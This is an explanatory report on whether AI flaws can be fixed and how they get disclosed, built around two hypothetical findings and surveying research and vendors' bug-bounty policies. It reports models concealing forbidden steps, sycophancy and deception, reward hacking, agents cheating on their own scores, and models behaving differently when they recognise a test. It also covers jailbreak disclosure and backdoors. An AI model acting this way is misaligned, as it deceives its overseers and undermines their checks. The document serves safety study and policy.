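Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Once they do, nobody can roll back all the existing copies, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which O'Brien and colleagues quote.

Software companies cannot delete old copies of their programs either, but their customers have a reason to install a patch because the flaw puts them at risk. A dangerous capability in an AI model mostly endangers people other than the model's user. Someone who wants to use the capability can keep the old version, and the developer gains little by publishing a safer one.

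Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without a classifier. The remaining safeguards are those built into the weights, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the ones currently available typically fail when users modify the model. The paper advises developers to find out before release what a hostile user could do with a modified version. Few developers seem to do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model with published results from hostile retraining done before release.

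This also limits what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a closed model, one whose weights it has kept private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. If that held for finding A, withdrawing the model would mainly delay attackers from getting a comparable tool. Software maintainers could use that time to find and repair flaws.

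### Fixes and mitigations

Whether a measure counts as a fix or only as a mitigation depends partly on who holds the weights.

| Measure | Developer keeps the weights | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers around the model | Mitigation | No protection against users who leave them out |
| Unlearning | Mitigation, since much of the knowledge remains | Weak mitigation, which further training can undo |
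| Filtering, or erasing reserved weights | Close to a fix for specialised knowledge | Mitigation that takes more effort to undo |
| Withdrawing the model | Fix | Not possible for existing copies |

Filtering comes closer to a fix than unlearning, which leaves much of the material in the model. A filtered model has to learn that material from scratch. But filtering requires training a new model, so a developer that receives finding A after training would have to build a replacement and withdraw the original.

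The experiments suggest that a model without hazardous knowledge of biology can be nearly as useful to most people, which would make it a reasonable alternative design. None of them shows a model losing the ability to find software flaws while keeping the ability to program. Withdrawing the model is therefore the only clear fix for finding A, but users would also lose everything else the model does.

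### From small models to the largest ones

The largest language model in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered version answered half of the public hazardous biology questions correctly. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. A multiple-choice score is also weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long task with tools, which finding A involves.

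Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so a few hazardous documents that slip past the filter could matter more.

It is also unclear whether a removed capability would be harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite on one of their measures. Outside researchers cannot settle this for the largest closed models because they do not have the weights. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none had said exactly what they removed or how they checked that the filtering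 worked.

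## Experiments on correcting misaligned behaviour

The skill in finding A is hard to remove because customers want it too. In finding B, a model sometimes takes a forbidden step in an office task and hides it. Nobody wants this behaviour, so a developer could in principle train it away without losing anything useful. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on chosen examples, in this case of a model keeping to its instructions and reporting truthfully what it did. Experiments on other kinds of misbehaviour give some idea of how well this would work, and of whether anyone could tell if it had worked.

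### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they can test corrections on the resulting model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and then reversed it. They gave the model 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly, and had another model judge whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They started with a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent,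 which was one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model, using a tool that splits its internal activity into components people can often interpret. One component was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They suggest that the model had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that the insecure code strengthened the malicious ones. If so, the correction only had to restore the model's usual character, which may be why so few examples were enough. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four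 open-weight models. Adjusting single components returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

The reversal was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some stayed above their original level. The model corrected with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Training on a different subject seems to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other areas without undoing the original tendency to write insecure code.

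Some of the speed of correction may also have come from the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples were enough to correct it, and another round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid correction largely disappeared, and they could misalign the corrected model again. They studied only one model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also warns that measured rates depend on the model, the data and the training set-up.

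Wang and colleagues say that their result applies only to this type of misalignment. They knew which behaviour to look for, could reproduce it easily and had caused it themselves with a short period of training. The developer in finding B would know the behaviour from the testers' report, but not which part of the training had produced it.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to correct a wider range of behaviour. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception (stating under pressure something the model knows to be false), reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

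For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents then saw the model's scores on three to five tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and they could not train the small model to copy a stronger one. Chen and colleagues kept a further test for each failure hidden from the agents.

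On the hidden tests, the top-scoring method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool in which another model invents new scenarios and talks to the target over several turns. Corrections trained against only one test did not generalise. The developer in finding B would therefore need examples and tests from many kinds of task, beyond those in the testers' report.

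The improvements were often partial. In a side experiment on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The corrections probably also made the model worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception. Each fall was within the margin of error, but the experiment's safety check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. This matters for finding B because a developer would gain little by making a model more honest about breaking its instructions if it also broke them more often.

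Chen and colleagues also tested the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. A slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for it. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The rules excluded any training data that made one of the ten failures significantly worse while reducing others.

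These results are encouraging for failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they point out that new or rare failures have no tests to train against. They also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, though none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where results are hard to check, automated research could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would make developers wrongly confident in their models.

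### Corrections that fail in other settings

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper showed in 2024 that safety training can fail to remove a behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. The researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and the behaviour survived several kinds of further training.

Such conditional behaviour can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful conversation, far more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code examples. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none.

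That rate is low, but the effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data instead of correcting the model afterwards. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 percent of the standard questions but to 22.3 percent of those with the formatting instruction. The researchers knew which cue to try because they had chosen the training data, and they doubt that a tester without this knowledge would guess it.

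They also describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published in late 2025, that used a process closer to Anthropic's real training. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

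MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success by changing the original training. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, so that it would not learn to associate cheating with misbehaviour in general. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using the method for its Claude models. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that after training with similar instructions, misalignment could reappear when a later prompt resembled them. The problem was usually smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, both features of Anthropic's set-up.

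Retraining the model on office tasks and testing it on more office tasks would therefore not be enough for finding B, because the tendency to conceal might remain when the model writes software or handles payments. Deleted log entries and incomplete summaries would also need separate checks. Chen and colleagues note that even lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that correcting one may not correct the other.

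### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the experiment that comes closest to finding B. They trained models to avoid covert actions, which are actions a model hides from the people it works for. Covert actions fell sharply, but the result is hard to interpret because the models showed awareness of being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its behaviour with real users may have improved less than its behaviour in tests.

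There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that showed almost no misalignment in tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Awareness of a test is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the result is false.

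*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many tests involve high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect it was being tested. Finding B is easier in this respect, because companies already use models for office work and testers could copy real tasks. Still, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a limited set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only when something marks the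 situation as a test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity, which made it behave during tests as it did with real users. This method may reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a closed model often lack.

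### What a thousand clean tests can show

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even if the model never notices that it is being tested. Suppose the developer in finding B retrains the model, and the rate of concealment falls from 3 percent of runs to 1 in 10,000. The testers then run 1,000 new tasks. Each run has a 0.9999 chance of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

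0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The testers would therefore see no concealment about nine times out of ten. The table gives the chance of missing the behaviour completely for other rates and numbers of tests. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the test tasks resemble real ones.

| Number of tests | Behaviour in 3 of 100 runs | Behaviour in 1 of 1,000 runs | Behaviour in 1 of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
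| 100 | 5% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 37% |
| 30,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5% |

If customers ran a million such tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 concealed steps daily. The team would need about 30,000 test runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. Each run in finding B is a long task, and a person or program has to compare what the model did with what it reported.

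A thousand runs without concealment are still useful evidence. If the true rate of concealment were above about 0.3 percent, this result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The testers could therefore be fairly confident that concealment had become at least ten times rarer than before, though they couldn't conclude that it had stopped.

A fix for the bug in the image library is much easier to check than a fix for finding B. If the researcher's picture no longer makes the memory overflow, the patch has worked for that input, and she can read the changed lines to see whether similar pictures could still cause problems. In finding B, the behaviour appears in 3 percent of runs, so a single rerun of a task has a 97 percent chance of not showing it even if the developer has changed nothing.

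Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a few reruns can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and repeated each request 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when each was tried once, and 74 percent harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts. For the safest of the five models, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. Harmless rewordings could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even thousands of reruns of one prompt may be a poor guide to how a model answers slightly different prompts.

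Testers can reduce the number of runs they need. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect answers from this altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This gives an estimate of how often the original model misbehaves. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, they applied the method to harmful answers, sycophancy and false statements, and finding B involves long tasks with many steps.

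In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then use the riskiest prompts to predict the risk from many more. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will get in use, and it cannot correct for a model that behaves differently in tests. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's method of simulating real use also becomes less precise as the behaviour gets rarer.

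### What "fixed" can mean for a disposition

Retraining the model in finding B may remove its tendency to conceal, but the developer can show only that the behaviour is rarer than some limit, in a particular version of the model and on particular kinds of task. For example, if the model concealed nothing in 30,000 runs, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of concealment on similar tasks was below about 1 in 10,000. A convincing claim would also include results from settings unlike the retraining examples, and evidence on whether the model recognised the tests.

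By this standard, retraining is a mitigation until somebody shows otherwise, although it can be a very effective one. Whether a rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how the model is used. For example, a company might let the model handle payments only if a person checks each one.

Withdrawing the model would still be a fix. Rolling users back to an earlier version would be a fix only if that version doesn't have the same tendency, and the developer would have to test it for that tendency in the same way.

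Any such claim also applies only to the version the developer tested. Rao and colleagues could misalign their model again after correcting it, and developers often keep training their models after release. When developers rerun old examples, as Cattell and colleagues propose, they would therefore have to measure a rate and repeat the measurement after each round of training.

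## Surveys of the channels that take reports of AI flaws

A developer can retrain or withdraw its model only after somebody tells it what the testers found. Testers under contract with the developer already have someone to tell, but anyone else needs a public reporting channel, whose rules may exclude findings like A and B.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The researchers took the companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample ranges from makers of large models to sellers of apps and data-science tools. They looked for each company's policy on its website, in a collection of security contact files and on the main bug-bounty platforms, through which companies pay outsiders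 for reporting bugs.

The sample contained 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI problems. The researchers divided the passages about AI into 422 units and coded each by theme. Two of them separately coded the same 100 units and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement).

The survey found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies, and another 8 percent offered only a contact address. In their policies, 18 percent of the companies mentioned AI problems, although about half of the model makers did. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 percent promised some legal protection to researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18 percent of the others.

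The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded certain kinds of finding. Model extraction means copying a private model by sending it many queries. Adversarial examples are deceptive inputs such as the T-shirt pattern. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Kind of finding | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
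|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are small, so one or two companies could shift a percentage considerably. In their introduction, Piao and colleagues also give 17 percent for hallucinations, which doesn't match their counts.

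Neither finding A nor finding B fits these categories well. Finding A is closest to harmful output, since the model writes working exploits, but a complaint about one harmful answer differs from a warning about what the model can do in general. Finding B involves no attack, and the model's individual answers may look ordinary.

### Twelve reporting systems

For FLARE-AI, the common reporting system, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who receive reports and people who file them.

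They identified five problems. Many researchers didn't know some channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those who found a form often could not tell whether it covered their finding. The information requested also varied widely, from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a US research organisation. Recipients rarely passed reports on, so someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company separately. Finally, few of the systems gave any guidance on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence.

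Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Without these details, a developer investigating finding B could spend weeks testing a version that conceals its actions less often than the one the reporter used.

Longpre and colleagues also recorded whether each reporting system accepted hazards, and none of the four developer forms did. Anthropic's form, Google's form and one of OpenAI's were for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's other form was for safety incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, accepts hazards, but its maintainers cannot retrain developers' models.

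FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and sorts reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Finding A has not caused harm, but someone with bad intent could use it, so it would be a vulnerability report. Finding B has probably not caused harm, and someone with bad intent probably could not use it, so it would be a hazard report. The form has optional fields for steps to reproduce the problem and for statistical evidence, and the team behind finding B would need both.

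The form then suggests sending security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC and harms that have already occurred to incident databases. It also suggests notifying the developer of any model that the reporter names. Longpre and colleagues do not name a coordinator for hazards, so finding B might reach only the developer.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the system on 1 July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). One of them is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review the reports, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors where warranted, and be able to issue CVE identifiers. Finding A would then face the same dispute over whether a capability can have an identifier.

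### Developers' own rules

OpenAI runs a security bug bounty that pays up to $20,000 per report. It explains in the rules that model safety issues do not fit the programme well because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It excludes jailbreaks and getting the model to write malicious code, unless they have a further security impact that OpenAI can verify directly. Researchers can report such problems through a separate form, without a reward. Even for vulnerabilities it accepts, OpenAI promises credit only if the report leads to a change in code or configuration. Under that wording, a report that led OpenAI to retrain a model might earn no credit.

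In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, planted text that hijacks an AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf), if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. OpenAI judges problems outside its listed categories case by case, looking for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

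This programme might accept finding B if the model were one of OpenAI's agents, because the clause on harmful actions does not require an attacker or a known fix. The testers would have to show that the concealed steps could do material harm. Finding A would probably fail the case-by-case test, because the experiments on unlearning and filtering offer no steps for fixing a model's hacking ability.

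Jailbreaks remain outside the Safety Bug Bounty, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons.

Google also excludes some problems with its models' outputs. Piao and colleagues quote Google as rejecting jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". Longpre and colleagues report that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends the fourth, content violations, to other channels.

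In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying the feedback options in Google's products. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and they received no acknowledgement after using it. They found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular answer. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Both are campaigning for better channels.

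They describe two programmes at Anthropic as of August 2026. To report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants need Anthropic's express consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already dealt with. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets hacking help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. These reporters sign no such agreement and receive no payment. They can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers.

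The Fable 5 programme closely resembles coordinated disclosure for software, but it covers ways around the model's safeguards, not the hacking ability those safeguards are meant to block. A tester who found that ability in a model without safeguards would have no jailbreak to submit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

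### Programmes for safeguard bypasses

UK government bodies have proposed more programmes of this kind. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, published *From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that they set out principles for programmes that pay for bypasses and for programmes that only receive reports. They drew on the NCSC's existing disclosure guidance and on AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

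Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports recommendations for developers running programmes to disclose safeguard bypasses. Developers were advised to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They were also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

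They left open how developers should mitigate a known bypass, and how anyone should judge its severity without knowing where people will use the model. Findings A and B present the same difficulties, but the proposed programmes are for bypasses, and neither finding involves one.

### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, has a channel that does cover dangerous capabilities. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about the risks of advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *Progress Update* defines capabilities of concern as those that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as offensive hacking. A member that made finding A in its own tests could therefore share it with the others, even if it knew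 of no fix.

Finding B is a less certain fit. The Forum's category of vulnerabilities includes weaknesses that affect a model's safety or intended functioning, and a habit of concealing forbidden steps could be one. But its examples, such as jailbreaks and deceptive inputs, involve an attacker.

The agreement is voluntary and applies only between member companies. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, named six of them in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Other developers, such as SpaceXAI, are not on his list. Outside testers cannot report flaws through the agreement, and software maintainers, who could reduce the harm in finding A, do not receive what the members share.

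The Forum says its members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no example of one company reporting a capability to another.

### Whether fixability explains the rules

OpenAI's wording suggests that vendors are more likely to accept reports of flaws that are easier to fix. Some of the Edinburgh figures fit this idea. Vendors always accept reports that one customer can read another's data, a flaw engineers can usually fix in ordinary code, and they seldom accept reports of hallucinations, which no one knows how to eliminate.

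The reasons vendors give for excluding findings provide less evidence that fixability matters to them. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said it was hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they could not patch the problem. Difficulty in fixing a problem may still explain some of the other answers. A company may call a behaviour expected because it has given up trying to change it, and when a problem is hard to reproduce, it is also hard to check whether a fix has worked.

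Adversarial examples are harder to reconcile with the idea. Four of the five vendors that mentioned them accepted them, although the problem, which CERT/CC described in its note on gradient descent, has no known fix. Five vendors is a very small sample, but the high acceptance of model extraction also points to another explanation. Piao and colleagues think vendors accept model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. They also found that nine of the 13 vendors with separate prices for AI problems paid more for them than for most other problems of similar severity, often because the vendors regarded their AI products as core assets.

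Vendors therefore seem most willing to accept findings that threaten their own property or their customers' accounts. Google's remark that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is also consistent with this explanation. Finding A fits this standard poorly because most of the harm would fall on people who run other companies' software. Finding B fits it better, at least where the model conceals its actions from a paying customer.

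Severity and outside pressure also affect which reports companies accept. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological weapons, even though blocking a jailbreak only mitigates the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's hacking programme to pressure from the US government, which reportedly got access to Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch. They also dispute Google's claim that jailbreaks take long-term effort to fix, because some methods can block a whole class of them using a few examples. How fixable a problem seems may therefore depend on how much effort a company has put into fixing it.

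Which reports a channel can accept also depends on what its recipients intend to do with them. The Forum's members can accept reports of capabilities because they do not promise to remove those capabilities, and another developer can use the warning to test its own models. A bug bounty is a poor fit for finding A partly because it is mainly meant to get a product repaired. Several proposals would create channels for warning governments and others who could prepare for a capability that no developer can remove.

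### What happens to reports in practice

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI section in its policy but patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies whose policies were "silent" on AI. They could not see the scope of ten private bounty programmes and did not examine companies' internal testing. The share of companies that would act on an AI finding may therefore be higher than 18 percent.

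An official channel does not guarantee a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's address for model safety issues to report a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation has contacts at several developers, and he says that they listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee any action. Both accounts come from people who want the system to change, but they concern serious findings that went to the right companies.

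Piao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Boucher and colleagues told several companies that invisible characters in a text could mislead their language models. Most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

The rules also change quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to what policies said about AI between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023, and OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty after their study ended. Neither they nor Longpre and colleagues measured how many reports vendors received, how long they took to answer, or how often a report led to a change in a model. Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to try FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws, but this tested how easy the form was to complete, not what recipients did with the reports.

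## Proposals for disclosing a finding that has no fix

If the developer in finding A cannot remove its model's hacking ability, other people can still prepare for it. Software maintainers can search their own code for the flaws the model would find, and hospitals can strengthen their networks. But they need a warning first, and organisations that receive reports of AI flaws rarely pass them on.

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for delivering such warnings in the United States. They modelled it loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and changed the design as they interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia. (A different O'Brien led the experiments on filtering hazardous biology out of training data.)

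### Warning the people who protect the target

O'Brien and colleagues take their definition of a dual-use capability from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The definition covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control or oversight through deception.

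Under the proposal, whoever discovers such a capability (the finder) reports it to the model's developer and to a central office called the coordinator. The finder may work for the developer, test models under contract, do independent research or belong to a government agency. The coordinator sorts the reports and forwards the important ones to defenders, meaning anyone able to reduce the harm. For a hacking capability, the defenders might include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and private security teams; for a biological one, health agencies and companies that make DNA to order. The finding stays private while the defenders prepare.

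In software, the coordinator looks for the vendor because the vendor can repair the product. O'Brien and colleagues propose also sending the report to the people who protect whatever an attacker might use the model against. The developer is still one of the defenders and can restrict access to the model, pause its release or guard its weights against theft, but others carry out much of the response. Agencies can test whether similar models have the same capability and whether the computers that run the electricity grid need strengthening. DNA companies can improve their screening of orders, and cloud providers can refuse to host a model. Most of these measures are mitigations that can work even if the developer never finds a fix.

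### Four gaps and seven recommendations

O'Brien and colleagues designed the system around four gaps they saw in 2024. One was in evaluation, because tests could miss dangerous capabilities and nobody had agreed which capabilities were dangerous enough to matter. Another was in reporting, because people had reasons to keep findings from the government. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. Employees and contractors had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Testing could also be illegal, for example if a tester's prompts led a model to derive classified nuclear information.

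The coordination gap was the lack of a suitable office to receive and share reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, was collecting some mandatory reports under the executive order. However, the Bureau was not set up to share reports widely, and its authority came from a law that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The defence gap was that no agency was clearly responsible for responding to some risks, particularly those specific to AI.

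Four of the recommendations are for the US government:

- Congress should create the coordinator and strengthen mandatory reporting.
- The president or Congress should name lead agencies for working groups of defenders, one group for each kind of risk.
- Congress should fund the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) so that the government can run or check evaluations itself.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or a similar body, should lead work on common terms and thresholds for reports.

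The other three proposals are that developers should accept outside reports of dangerous capabilities, write plans for responding to particular capabilities, and help the working groups find capabilities that would be useful for defence.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement that O'Brien and colleagues had wanted Congress to strengthen. Even without such a system, developers have told governments about some dangerous capabilities.

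### Two invented cases

O'Brien and colleagues work through one case that closely resembles finding A. Partway through training, a developer finds in testing that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model and limits its deployment.

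Federal agencies and the developer then use the model itself to find flaws in several infrastructure sectors so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar abilities and attacks US infrastructure, with little effect. The ending is encouraging, but it depends on the defenders having a full year.

In the other case, academic researchers test a protein design tool before its release. They find that, with further training on pathogen data, it can produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. Some of these designs would also pass screening by DNA companies, which compare orders with known pathogens. If the law requires the developer to report the finding, the researchers tell the developer, which tells the coordinator. If the law doesn't require this, or the developer stays silent, the researchers can use a whistleblower channel.

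A working group led by the health or defence department then confirms the result in a laboratory. Its members could ask the developer to restrict access, develop better screening with DNA companies and explore using the tool to design vaccines. According to forecasts in the scenario, many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. O'Brien and colleagues do not say whether the defenders finish in time. The capability also improves gradually from one version to the next, so the working group has to keep monitoring it after the first report.

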